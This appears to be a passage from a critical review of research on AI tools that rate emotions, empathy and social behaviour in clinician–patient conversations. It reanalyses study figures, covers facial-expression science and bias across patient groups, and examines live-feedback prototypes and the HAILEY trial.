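Rating how people behave towards each other might be easier than naming what they feel. Bedmutha, Bascom and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-generated feedback on social signals in patient–provider communication*, tried to automate such behaviour ratings using 145 primary care visits that another team had recorded between 2002 and 2006. Three trained coders rated 690 three-minute slices on the RIAS scales. The researchers then trained several simple classifiers to reproduce the ratings from patterns of turns, pauses and interruptions.

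The researchers dropped irritation, nervousness, sadness and emotional distress before training the classifiers, because the coders had seen signs of them so rarely that there were almost no examples to learn from. The study therefore could not test the ratings of sadness and distress, which would be the most useful ones to a doctor who wants to know when a patient is suffering.

For the eight remaining signals, most of them rated separately for clinician and patient, the classifiers had to tell an average rating from a high one. The researchers scored them by macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, and is high only if both are:

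F1 = (2 × precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for "high" and "average", so a classifier can't score well by getting only the more common rating right. At least one classifier beat the study's baseline on seven of 15 ratings: the clinician's dominance, and the warmth, engagement and interactivity of both people. None beat it on the clinician's empathy, which the coders rated high in only 39 slices.

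Some of these gains over the baseline look inflated. The baseline was supposed to give the most common rating every time. Coders rated the clinician's engagement as high in 562 of the 690 slices, so always answering "high" would score about 0.45. The study lists a baseline of only 0.116, which is much closer to the score for always answering "average", the rarer rating. The best classifier scored 0.477, only slightly above 0.45. For the patient's engagement, the gain almost disappears, at 0.469 against a recalculated baseline of about 0.47. The gain for the clinician's dominance is larger, at 0.516 against about 0.40.

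A later, harder test used 108 new visits to 15 clinicians at clinics linked to two universities, in Washington state and San Diego. The table shows the classifiers' balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%.

| Social signal | Clinician | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 57.7% | not tested |
| Engagement | 51.3% | 49.6% |
| Interactivity | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Warmth | 44.8% | 51.2% |

Bedmutha and colleagues conclude that three of the models, which estimate the clinician's dominance, the clinician's engagement and the patient's warmth, show potential to work on new visits. Only the result for dominance is clearly better than chance. The models also passed the study's fairness test, which used a ratio called demographic parity to compare white patients with patients of other races. The ratio compares how often each group receives a given rating, so random ratings would also pass.

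These older classifiers did not use the words people said. In *SocialLM*, the same laboratory gave LLMs the transcripts instead. Bedmutha and colleagues report that models from three families reliably detected the 20 social behaviours without extra training. If that holds, it would be a large improvement on the 2024 results, and would mean that much of what coders hear as warmth or dominance is reflected in the words.

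However, the word "reliably" needs the same check as the spine-clinic figures, because the ratings were again very uneven. If coders almost never mark a patient as distressed, a model that labels every patient "not distressed" will agree with them nearly every time. For a coaching tool, the important measure is the share of distressed patients that the model identifies.

Performance in *SocialLM* also varied with the patient's race and with the part of the visit. The variation by race is a problem because the laboratory built its earlier system to make clinicians aware of racial bias in how they talk to patients. If a dashboard rates a doctor as less warm with Black patients than with white ones, the doctor may really be less warm, or the model may be worse at recognising warmth in those visits. The doctor can't tell which from the dashboard. The team's weighting by racial group can correct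 for differences in the model's performance only if there are enough hand-coded visits from every group.

### Finding empathy

Other researchers have tried to detect empathy itself. The oncology system that Chen and colleagues built in 2020 is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still one of the few tested on a large set of real consultations. They used 435 recorded visits, almost 165 hours of audio. Coders had marked 270 exchanges in which a patient expressed a negative emotion, and any empathic reply from the oncologist. The coders' agreement (kappa) was 0.71, but it was probably higher because each coder checked the other's marks instead of coding independently.

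The software cut the recordings into clips of about 25 seconds and ranked them by how likely each one was to contain such an exchange. Only 2.1% of the clips contained one. The team scored the ranking by average precision, which is roughly the share of selected clips that contain such an exchange, averaged over every point at which a listener working down the list might stop. The best version of the software scored 7.61%, while random ranking would score 2.10%.

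That is more than three times better than chance, but it still means many false alarms. A reviewer would have to play about 400 clips to hear half of the 76 exchanges in the test recordings, or about 11 clips for each exchange found. That error rate would be far too high for prompting clinicians during a visit, but the estimates are useful for research staff who would otherwise listen to everything. They could find half of the exchanges by listening to 6.6% of the audio, and 80% by listening to 23.5%.

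Words helped much more than sound. The best set of word-based features scored 7.38% on its own, against 3.97% for pitch, loudness and similar measures, even though the speech recogniser got about 45% of the words wrong. The recordings had nearly four speakers on average, which made it hard for the software to tell who was talking. A modern system would start from a far better transcript, so the 2020 result is a poor guide to what is possible now. The study also can't show whether patients' emotions were harder to detect than doctors' empathy, because its labels combined the two.

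Automated ratings of therapists have come closer to human ratings. *A technology prototype system for rating therapist empathy from audio recordings* describes an older system for addiction counselling that scored the therapist's empathy over a whole session from automatically transcribed speech. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.643, and it sorted sessions into high and low empathy with 81% accuracy. With transcripts typed by people, the figures rose to 0.721 and 86%. The correlation is the more convincing result, because a program that always gave the same answer could not produce a correlation. Empathy is easier to score over a whole session than at a single moment in a visit, since errors on individual sentences can cancel out.

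CommSense's results look better still, with an average balanced accuracy of 77.9%, but Wang and colleagues did not test it on real consultations. Of their 40 participants, 35 were nursing or medical students and only five were practising palliative care clinicians. The participants read the clinician's lines aloud from eight scripts that the research team had written, while a researcher read the patient's lines. Four scripts showed good communication and four showed bad, and the team had tagged the relevant lines in advance.

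| What CommSense judged | Good examples | Bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (pauses, listening, not interrupting) | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| Responding to emotion | 86.1% | 72.9% |
| Clarity | 77.6% | 79.5% |
| Seeking the patient's understanding | 75.5% | not tested |
| Empathy | 66.0% | not tested |

CommSense was least accurate at measuring empathy, partly because empathy has no simple marker. It could assess clarity by counting long sentences and medical terms, and it used open-ended questions as a sign that a clinician was seeking the patient's understanding. For empathy, the team relied on a language model trained on a public collection of labelled sentences, and the model's precision and recall were both about two thirds.

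The high score for responding to emotion is somewhat suspect. Under one rule, clinicians got credit when the emotional tone of their words, positive or negative, matched the patient's, so a gloomy reply could earn credit without showing any understanding. Under another, they got credit for pausing for ten seconds after a statement full of negative emotion. Many people also read the same eight scripts, so the test mainly shows that the system could recognise certain prepared lines in different voices. Real clinicians would say things that the team had not thought to include in the scripts.

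Some errors also came from how participants performed the scripts, not from the software. Several tags in the bad scripts marked places where the clinician should have interrupted the patient, but more than half of the participants didn't do this convincingly. CommSense found only 55.8% of the bad examples of presence, partly because some of the interruptions never happened.

Recent LLMs agree with people fairly well on this kind of judgement, at least in psychotherapy. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect. Agreement between the LLM and human ratings was 0.749 for whether therapists offered an interpretation of the client's experience and 0.732 for whether they explored it further, but only 0.601 for whether they reacted with emotion. The human raters also agreed less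 with each other on emotional reactions. They were trained psychology students, not clinicians, and they rated just 50 utterances for each quality.

### Is it easier to judge the clinician or the patient?

The better results mostly concern the clinician. Automated ratings of therapists' empathy correlate substantially with human ratings, while the open-source systems in Shenzhen found one of 21 emotions other than happiness and the video version of Google's AMIE scored 29% on patients' emotional state. But much of the talk in therapy is about feelings, and the CommSense clinicians read from scripts. Patients' emotions might also be easier to recognise in psychotherapy than in a spine clinic. The metrics differ too, so comparing 0.643 with 24.6% doesn't show how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

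The primary care study comes closest to a fair comparison, because it rated clinicians and patients on the same scales in the same visits. The classifiers were not consistently more accurate for either group. On the new visits, they did slightly better on clinicians' engagement than on patients', but worse on clinicians' warmth. Nearly all of the scores were close to chance, so we can't tell from them which group the classifiers rate more accurately.

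The psychotherapy study suggests that accuracy depends more on whether the evidence is in the words than on who is speaking. Its LLM ratings agreed more closely with human ratings on how much clients revealed about themselves (0.781) than on any of the four aspects of the therapist's empathy. Clients disclose things in words, so a transcript contains nearly all the evidence. A therapist's warmth may lie partly in tone, as may the frustration in a patient's one-word answer. Clinicians usually put their questions, explanations and acknowledgements into words, but the early studies of empathic opportunities found that patients mostly hint at what they feel.

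The software's reports about a patient's emotions are also harder to check than its reports about what a doctor said. Anyone can check a recording to confirm that a doctor asked no open-ended questions. But none of these studies used the patient's own account as the reference label; they all relied on listeners, coders or the people who wrote the scripts. So when software reports that a patient was calm, these tests can confirm at most that other listeners thought so too.

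## Can outward signs show what a patient feels, and when do they mislead?

When the man with the lung nodule says "that's fine", most observers might label him calm. A system that gives the same label then counts as correct, even if he lies awake that night worrying. The match is evidence of what he feels only if the observers were right, and those in the spine-clinic study often disagreed with one another.

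Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, found that a commercial program's scores of people's expressions matched an observer's scores much better than the people's own ratings of what they had felt. They showed joyful, frightening, sad and neutral video clips to 148 healthy Korean adults, who each watched alone in front of a webcam and later rated their emotions. The program, iMotions, scored their expressions, and an experienced rater scored a sample of still frames by eye. The program and the rater agreed almost perfectly on joy (an intraclass correlation of 0.94) and moderately on the other expressions (about 0.7). The correlation between the program's scores and the people's own ratings was 0.43 for joy, 0.28 for anxiety and 0.14 for sadness, and the sadness correlation could easily be due to chance.

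The sad clips explain part of the gap. People rated their sadness at a median of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9, but their median score for negative expression was 0.18, barely above the 0.17 recorded during the neutral clips. They were alone, and a patient facing a doctor might show more sadness or take more care to hide it.

### What should count as the right answer?

Developers can check an estimate of a patient's feelings against observers' labels, the patient's own report or what later happens to the patient, and a match means something different in each case.

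| Reference standard | What a match can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observers' labels | The software notices what other people notice | Whether the patient felt it |
| The patient's own report | The estimate fits a feeling that the patient recognised and was willing to name | Feelings that the patient missed, hid or had no words for |
| A later clinical outcome | The signal predicts something important, such as a diagnosis | Whether emotion has anything to do with it |

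Collections of acted speech use another kind of label, the emotion that researchers asked the speaker to perform. Giordano, Giacomelli and Graziosi (2026) point out in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* that this label doesn't record what a listener heard, let alone what the speaker felt. In their view, the right label depends on the system's purpose. By that reasoning, observers' labels would suit a coaching tool that reports only that an attentive colleague would have heard worry at this point, but they can't support the claim that the patient is worried.

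In one test, AI models matched listeners' judgements of emotion in speech better than they matched the speakers' own reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained models on podcast speech that listeners had labelled, then tested them on 273 monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers had rated their own feelings right after talking. Agreement was scored on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. On arousal, the best model scored 0.48 against listeners' labels and 0.03 against the speakers' own ratings. On pleasantness, the models that used the transcript fell from just over 0.6 to just over 0.3.

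The listeners did no better. Agreement between their average ratings and the speakers' own ratings was 0.35 for pleasantness, and there was none for arousal. A system that copied the listeners' ratings perfectly would have agreed with the speakers no more than the listeners did.

Agreement was much higher in a second collection, at 0.78 for pleasantness and 0.56 for arousal. But those speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were partly judging as observers. A hospital that wants to use patients' reports as a reference should probably ask for them soon after the visit, before patients watch the recording.

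Self-reports can also mislead. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) note in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* that a person may be unaware of an emotion or, in a condition called alexithymia, unable to put it into words. A patient may also say on a hospital questionnaire that all is well, just to be polite. No blood test or scan can establish what a patient feels. Barrett and colleagues cite combined analyses of hundreds of experiments that found no bodily pattern unique to any one emotion. In anger, for instance, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same.

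Still, patients' reports can reveal feelings that observers miss, including fear, the emotion a doctor would most want to catch. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of simulated customer service conversations, more than 70% of the labels for fear and for relief came from the participants alone, with no match from outside annotators.

Software can beat human observers on this standard. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Five LLMs, all from 2024 or earlier, found on average half of the emotions the writers had marked. Human annotators who shared the writer's age group, sex and race found 29%, and other annotators found 24%. But about three in five labels were wrong, for the LLMs and the human annotators alike.

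Researchers can test a signal against later outcomes without asking anyone about feelings, but a signal can predict an outcome without showing what the patient feels. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face. According to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*, this can begin up to ten years before the diagnosis in people with a sleep disorder that puts them at high risk. A program that measured facial stillness might therefore predict the disease well. If it also labelled the still face "sad", the later diagnosis would not confirm that the patient had felt sad.

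### The dispute over facial expressions

Paul Ekman, who helped create the catalogue of facial movements, and the psychologists who followed him hold that a few basic emotions evolved with characteristic expressions, so people everywhere tend to scowl in anger, smile in happiness and widen their eyes in fear. Much commercial software uses their list of basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

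In 2019, Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence on how reliably each emotion produces its expected facial expression and how specific that expression is to the emotion. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a specific one if people rarely scowl for other reasons, such as confusion or concentration. To read emotions from faces, a system needs expressions that are both reliable and specific across situations and cultures.

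Researchers have concluded that the facial expressions expected for an emotion occur more often than chance but too inconsistently to diagnose it. In a set of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, the expected expression appeared in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. Outside the laboratory, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters in one study, and 25 of 119 in another, gave the smile with raised cheeks and wrinkled eyes that many people take as a sign of real happiness. All 8 fighters in the first study were interacting with other people when they smiled this way.

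When researchers asked volunteers in several countries to pose anger, fear and surprise, the volunteers made the expected faces in fairly similar ways. But those poses differed from the faces people make spontaneously, so software trained on posed pictures may be learning what people believe emotions look like.

The 19% figure has direct consequences for a coaching tool. Suppose that a patient is sad in 100 of 1,000 moments, and that the software flags only the expected sad face. It finds 19 of the 100, a recall of 19%. Most studies never counted how often the same face appears without the emotion, so assume 5%, because patients also frown at bright lights and long words. That adds 45 false alarms in the other 900 moments:

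precision = 19 / (19 + 45) = 0.30

Seven in ten alerts would be wrong. Some lawmakers share the concern about the scientific basis of such tools.

Psychologists have since drawn opposite conclusions from nearly the same numbers. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones were included. The strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expected expression correlated at 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their expected facial expressions. A 2023 reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, argued that the association was up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and that the 2021 analysis had left out studies that would have made it larger.

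Both sides have a point, because they set different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable support for a theory that emotions influence facial expressions. But squaring it gives 0.09, so differences in the emotion account for about 9% of the differences in expression. The unexplained 91% matters a great deal to a clinician, who has to judge one patient's face.

### The best case for reading emotion

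Supporters of basic emotion theory have also revised it. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also count voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body as signals. If they are right, the low figures for faces are partly due to tests that covered too few emotions and too few kinds of signal.

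*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a large study by Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, supports the view that faces can show what people feel. It collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers looked for any facial pattern that went with a reported feeling, rather than for six fixed expressions, and they could predict at least 12 kinds of feeling. When they averaged the facial expressions of everyone who watched a video, their predictions of the average feeling correlated with people's reports at 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan.

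That is strong evidence that faces carry information about emotion, but weaker evidence for a clinical tool, because a doctor has only one patient's face to read, not an average of 19, and predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. The researchers had also told participants to use their faces expressively, which patients aren't told to do, after people in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. The lead author worked at Hume AI, which develops emotion-sensing software.

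Context may help more than a better reading of the face. El-Tawil and colleagues had an LLM grade how much each monologue mattered to the speaker, from 1 to 5. Where it mattered most, the LLM's estimates of pleasantness correlated with the speakers' own ratings at 0.8. Where it mattered little, the correlation was close to zero. This is encouraging for medicine, since news about their lungs matters a lot to patients. However, one model supplied both the grades and the estimates, and the monologues averaged about 275 words, far more than the six words the man with the nodule said.

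It also makes sense for an AI to read patients' words as well as their faces, because people may control their faces more than their words. A patient who hides their sadness might still mention a brother who died. In one dataset in *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, facial cues of anger, fear and sadness tended to predict people's own reports less well than their language did.

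Learning what is normal for each person can also improve accuracy. *MuMTAffect* (2025), which deals with physiological signals, notes that classifiers often perform much worse on people who were not in their training data, because people differ in their resting state and in how strongly they react. *Modelling the Interplay of Eye-Tracking Temporal Dynamics and Personality for Emotion Detection* (2025) found that eye movements and personality scores improved estimates in 73 volunteers. A clinic could compare a patient's voice today with a recording from last month, but on a first visit, when the doctor knows the patient least, the software would have no earlier recording to use.

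### When illness changes the signs

Nearly all of this research used healthy people. Choi and colleagues screened out anyone with a psychiatric or neurological history, and Yeung and colleagues excluded patients with speech impairments, severe cognitive impairment or psychological illness. These exclusions reduce confounding, but they also leave out many of the patients a coaching tool would be used with.

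The clearest evidence that faces can mislead comes from Parkinson's disease. Up to 92% of people with the disease have reduced facial expression, according to *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease*. In an experiment reported in *Problems with Facial Mimicry Might Contribute to Emotion Recognition Impairment*, patients' faces moved much less than healthy people's as they watched funny videos, yet the patients reported about as much amusement. In *Dynamic Facial Expressions Analysis Based Parkinson's Disease Auxiliary Diagnosis* (2025), a program identified 80.9% of the emotional expressions posed by healthy people and 58.2% of those posed by patients.

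Clinicians make similar mistakes. *Emotional cues from expressive behavior of women and men with Parkinson's disease* reports that health practitioners tend to mistake people with the disease for sad, hostile or emotionless. A program trained on such practitioners' labels would repeat the error, and would score well when tested against labels of the same kind. But a clinic cannot ignore every sad reading from these patients, because depression is common in Parkinson's disease.

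Facial palsy weakens or distorts one side of the face, usually because of nerve damage. *Facing Asymmetry* (2024) compared 36 patients with 36 healthy people, all posing happiness. One family of classifiers recognised 97.4% of the healthy people's smiles and 58.3% of the patients'. The two groups sat in front of different cameras, which could explain some of the gap, so the researchers also generated 200 artificial faces and changed only their symmetry. All 17 classifiers responded less strongly as the faces became more lopsided.

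Training software on patients with the same condition helps it read their expressions. *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy* cites a project with pictures of 45 patients in which accuracy rose from 24% to 67% after the software was trained on palsy faces, though it still got about one expression in three wrong.

Treatment can mislead software too. Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, followed 11 patients who received botulinum toxin to relax overactive facial muscles. Three weeks later the patients reported better social well-being, but FaceReader, a widely used commercial program, detected no change in any of the seven emotions they posed. FaceReader calculates emotions from muscle movement, which the injections reduce. The study was small and had no control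 group, but the mechanism would also apply to cosmetic injections.

Pain is harder to separate from emotion because it changes the face directly, lowering the brows and narrowing the eyes. A program with six emotion labels has to assign one of them to that expression, perhaps anger. *SynPAIN* (2025) tested FaceReader on computer-generated faces and found that it failed on 12.4% of faces showing pain, against 1.2% of neutral ones. A visit summary based on its readings could therefore leave out the moments when the patient was suffering most.

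The evidence on depression and autism is thin. An old survey, *Face Expression Recognition and Analysis* (2012), lists both among the causes of lost facial expression. A depressed patient with a flat face and voice might come out as "neutral", and an autistic patient who looks away in order to listen might come out as disengaged. Error rates are even harder to find for several everyday situations, although the way the software works suggests what would go wrong:

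- Sedation slows speech and slackens the face, so a drowsy patient could seem sad or uninterested.
- A patient with hearing loss may answer late, speak loudly and watch the doctor's lips. Software could mistake the delay for reluctance and the volume for irritation.
- A mask hides the mouth, including the pressed lips of the man with the nodule, and leaves only the eyes and brows.
- With an interpreter, much of the audio and all of the translated words come from someone who isn't ill. The wait for each translation also looks like a long pause.

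Developers have little data to fix these problems. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a systematic review, describes one dataset of pictures from 95 patients with Parkinson's disease and another of 1,302 videos from stroke patients. Unusually, the stroke videos are labelled for pain, strain and tiredness.

### Who gets the wrong reading?

SynPAIN also reports some of the largest recent differences by race. FaceReader failed on 11.4% of Black faces, compared with 1.0% of white, 0.8% of East Asian and 2.2% of Middle Eastern faces. It failed on 6.8% of older faces and 1.2% of young ones, and on 6.6% of men and 2.0% of women. Because the faces were synthetic, the researchers could vary race, age and expression, but the rates may differ for real patients under clinic lighting.

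Better training data would close only part of the accuracy gap between young and older faces. In *Faces or Models?* (2026), human raters recognised 85% of the expressions on young faces and 76% on older ones, and older raters had no advantage with faces of their own age. A simple classifier that used only the positions of points on the face showed almost the same drop, from 87.1% to 78.8%. When trained on young faces, it scored 75.9% on older ones. Training on older faces therefore added about three percentage points, and most of the drop came from the faces themselves.

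The same facial reading can mean different things for men and women. In Choi and colleagues' study, women's faces showed more joy than men's during the funny clips, although the two groups' own ratings of joy did not differ significantly. A program that used one threshold for everyone would rate the women as happier. For anxiety, expressions correlated with men's reports (0.31) but not clearly with women's (0.11), though with about 75 people in each group, the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

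Culture seems to change the strength of facial expressions more than their form. Cowen and colleagues found that many facial movements accompanied similar feelings in Japan and Western countries but differed in intensity. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, a review, also found broad consistency across cultures, with East Asian groups tending to tone down their expressions more. Software trained on Americans' facial expressions would probably underestimate how strongly many Japanese patients feel. Error rates from real consultations that can be compared across languages are hard to find.

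Tests may miss some differences in a program's accuracy between groups because the people who label the test recordings make the same errors. *Learning to Unveil* cites clinical studies in which staff often underestimated and undertreated the pain of Black patients compared with white patients. If such staff label the recordings, a program that also underestimates Black patients' pain will match their labels and appear accurate for every group.

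## What can a system tell a clinician while the conversation is still going on?

How fast an in-visit prompt must arrive depends on what the clinician needs to do with it. When the man with the lung nodule fell silent, his doctor had four seconds to ask what was wrong before the man said "that's fine" and the doctor moved on to the booking desk. To change that reply, a system would have had to detect the silence, estimate what it meant and prompt the doctor within those four seconds. A slower prompt could still have helped, because the doctor could have come back to the scan before the visit ended.

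Developers have built or proposed four main kinds:

| Form | What the clinician sees | How soon it must arrive | What it costs in attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient display | A shape or colour that changes with the tone of the conversation | Within seconds, or the clinician can't tell what caused the change | Repeated glances, and some thought about what the shape means |
| Count | Each person's share of the talking, or a tally of interruptions | Within seconds for an interruption, within a minute or so for talking time | A glance, then a decision about whether to talk less |
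| Distress alert | A message that the patient may be upset | Ideally before the subject changes, at the latest before the patient leaves | An interruption, then a judgement about whether the alert is right |
| Suggested sentence | Words to say next | Before the clinician starts to reply | Reading while the patient is talking or waiting |

Computers are now fast enough for most of this. Google's AMIE, for example, takes 2.6 seconds on average to respond to a patient. The clinician's attention is more limited, because during a visit a doctor is already listening, working out a diagnosis and often taking notes.

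Still, people can use advice while they talk. Some supervisors coach trainee therapists during sessions, through an earpiece ("bug-in-the-ear") or on a screen ("bug-in-the-eye"). *A Case for Leveraging Generative AI to Expand and Enhance Training* (2025) cites research in which this made trainees more competent and strengthened their relationships with clients. The method is rare because each session needs two professionals, and the paper proposes AI as a cheaper substitute. This is probably the best argument for in-visit prompts. But a human supervisor follows the conversation and can choose a good moment to give advice, so the benefits may not carry over to software that does either badly.

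### Displays of the clinician's own behaviour

The best-documented prototypes showed clinicians their own behaviour rather than the patient's feelings. The University of Washington and Microsoft Research developed one called Entendre, which Patel, Hartzler and colleagues described in *Visual Feedback on Nonverbal Communication* in 2013. Its screen showed affiliation (warmth, trust and rapport) as a small blue moon that grew into a large yellow sun, and control (dominance and influence) as a seesaw with a ball that rolled towards whoever was dominating the conversation.

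Sixteen health professionals, including five emergency medical technicians, four nurses and one physician, each talked for 10 to 12 minutes with an actor playing a shy young woman at a first counselling meeting. A researcher, rather than software, watched live video and adjusted the display by hand, every 6.5 seconds on average, without telling the participants. The study therefore tested whether people could use such a display, but not whether software could run it.

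Ten of the 16 said they would use the tool at work, two said they would not and four were unsure. Half thought it had improved how they dealt with the actor, and three thought it had made things worse. On a five-point scale, they rated it 3.8 for informative and 3.0 for distracting. Four had trouble interpreting the shapes or knowing how to change them. One man felt he had to stop talking, even in the middle of a topic, when the seesaw tipped towards him. That could do harm in a real visit, where a doctor sometimes needs several minutes to explain a treatment. The journal version, *Real-time Feedback on Nonverbal Clinical Communication* (Hartzler, Patel and colleagues, 2014), concludes that clinicians found the approach acceptable. This fairly summarises their opinions, but none of them was treating a patient at the time.

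The actor's ratings of each participant's empathy correlated strongly with the average level of affiliation on the display (0.815) but had no relationship with the level of control. Many participants found the seesaw, which showed control, especially easy to read, but it may have had little to do with empathy.

Seven participants came back four weeks later to judge a new design, a lotus flower that grew a pair of petals every minute. The first three found this too slow, and one said he could no longer tell what he had been talking about when the display changed. Patel and colleagues then made the newest petals change in real time, which most of the others liked. But these participants were watching a replay of their earlier conversation, so their reactions don't show whether frequent changes would be distracting during a live one.

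Faucett, Lee and Carter (2017), in *I Should Listen More*, tested ReflectLive, a working system that ran inside a video call. Two circles grew as the clinician and the patient spoke, and a counter recorded the clinician's interruptions, ignoring overlaps shorter than 1.5 seconds. If the clinician looked away for more than two seconds, a red bar flashed at the edge of the screen. A small indicator showed whether the clinician's face was centred.

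Nine doctors and a psychologist each held two video consultations with an actor who played a different patient each time. All ten received feedback only in the second consultation.

| Measure | Without feedback | With feedback | Clinicians who improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's share of the talking, average | 64.7% | 62.8% | 7 of 10 |
| Time with gaze on the screen, average | 85.2% | 87.6% | 7 of 10 |
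| Interruptions by clinicians, total | 38 | 19 | 6 of 10 |

Faucett and colleagues report that only the change in gaze was statistically significant (p = 0.035). The evidence for that change is weak. Two clinicians scored 100% in both visits, and seven of the other eight improved. If the feedback made no difference, the chance of at least seven improvements out of eight would be 9/256, or 0.035. A test that also allowed for the feedback making gaze worse would give 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Three of the seven improved by less than one percentage point. The clinicians had also just had a practice visit and a demonstration of the measures, so some might have improved without the flashing bar.

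Three clinicians account for all of the fall in interruptions. They went from 21 interruptions to one, while the other seven went from 17 to 18. Perhaps some people respond much better to a counter than others, or perhaps the number of interruptions varies a lot from one visit to the next.

All ten clinicians expected the feedback to distract them, but nine said afterwards that it had not. The tenth complained that the gaze warning was inaccurate and flashed too often, but the recording showed that the warning was correct, and the actor said the clinician had not made eye contact. Another clinician found it hard to concentrate on the patient while wondering whether he was talking too much. A urologist looked away more with the feedback than without it because he had to write his notes.

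Several pointed out that the counts could mislead. A psychiatrist said that she sometimes had to interrupt patients to stop them from criticizing themselves, and others said that doctors naturally talk more at the end of a visit, when they explain the plan. Faucett and colleagues suggest that software could account for the stage of the visit, for example by treating an early interruption as more serious than a late one.

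### Have newer systems reached real visits?

No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown such prompts to clinicians during visits with real patients. *Exploring a Real-time Feedback Display of Non-verbal Cues in Online Work Meetings* (Chow, Rutishauser and colleagues, 2025) cites only the Washington and Microsoft project and ReflectLive as examples of live feedback for clinicians. The most recent tests involve training exercises, simulated clients or other kinds of work. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training*, for instance, mental health professionals received immediate feedback during a training exercise.

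Chow and colleagues' own system gave 18 office workers live signals about their smiling, nodding, gaze and posture, in at least ten real meetings each. The workers became more aware of their behaviour, but stressed that any change had to come at a natural moment. A doctor who nods when prompted may well nod at the wrong sentence. The researchers had chosen simple behaviours because people often don't know how to improve something as broad as "engagement", a problem Entendre's users also had with the sun and moon.

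The closest recent test of a live emotion display used written chat. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, asked 12 trained peer supporters in Singapore to chat for about half an hour with a distressed client played by an LLM. Peer supporters, often volunteers, offer emotional support without a professional licence. The system tracked the client's emotions in graphs and, after each message, suggested three possible replies.

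Half of the supporters barely looked at the graphs or ignored them, and only three used them actively. One supporter called them both "stressful" and potentially helpful. The software wrote the client's messages and graphed the emotions it had put into them, so the graphs were probably more accurate than any estimate of a real patient's feelings. Better emotion recognition alone would not have made the other supporters use them, because most preferred to rely on what the client wrote.

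The suggested replies were more popular. Nine of the 12 supporters used them, usually after some rewording. But three said suggestions often came too late, sometimes after they had already replied, and four found them poorly matched to the conversation. Six mental health professionals who reviewed the chats still found that supporters missed signs of distress and gave advice too early. In one chat, the client wrote of wanting to "escape from all these", a possible sign of risk that called for further questions.

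### Suggested sentences and the HAILEY trial

The strongest evidence that AI can improve the wording of an empathic reply comes from a randomised trial of a system called HAILEY. *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes the trial, which recruited 300 users of TalkLife, an online peer-support platform. After basic training in empathy, each participant wrote replies to ten existing posts. The 139 people in the AI group could click for help after drafting a reply, and HAILEY would suggest adding or replacing a sentence, for example changing "Don't worry!" to "It must be a real struggle!" The other 161 people wrote without it.

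An AI model scored the replies for empathy from 0 to 6. The AI group averaged 1.77 and the control group 1.48, and the difference divided by the control group's score gives the trial's headline result:

(1.77 − 1.48) / 1.48 = 0.196, or 19.6%

The figure is correct, but the difference is only 0.29 points on a six-point scale, and both averages are low. The effect is small (a standardised difference of 0.24). HAILEY was also trained to make edits that increase expressed empathy, so its wording may inflate an automatic score. In a better check, other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies. They preferred the AI group's replies 47% of the time and the control group's 37%, and rated the rest as equal.

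The statistical tests treat the 3,000 replies as independent, although each person wrote ten. Replies from the same person tend to be similar, so the published p values are too small. The main result would probably remain significant after a correction, because its p value is very small.

People who said they found writing replies difficult gained 38.9%, compared with 11.9% for those who did not. However, the researchers asked about difficulty after the writing, when HAILEY might already have influenced their answers. Prior experience is a safer guide because the researchers asked about it at the start. People with no experience of peer support gained 33.7%, compared with 12.5% for those with experience. If the same holds for clinicians, suggested wording would help students more than experienced doctors.

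The trial shows that people can use an AI's wording, often adapting it, to write replies that readers find more empathic. It can't show whether the original writers would have felt better understood, because they never saw the replies. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) explain in the trial's preprint that asking the original writers would have raised ethical risks. The researchers also filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm for safety.

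Speech in a clinic differs from this task in ways that make suggestions harder to use:

- A peer supporter could draft, ask for help and revise before anyone saw the result. In Bylund and Makoul's recordings, a patient's emotional statement and the physician's response together took about 26 seconds.
- A written sentence reads the same whether the writer composed it or clicked on it. A patient can hear a flat voice and see a doctor's eyes move to a screen.
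- HAILEY received the whole message as text. A spoken "that's fine" may contain the worry only in its tone.
- The participants were not clinicians, so they did not also have to weigh a diagnosis or explain a scan.

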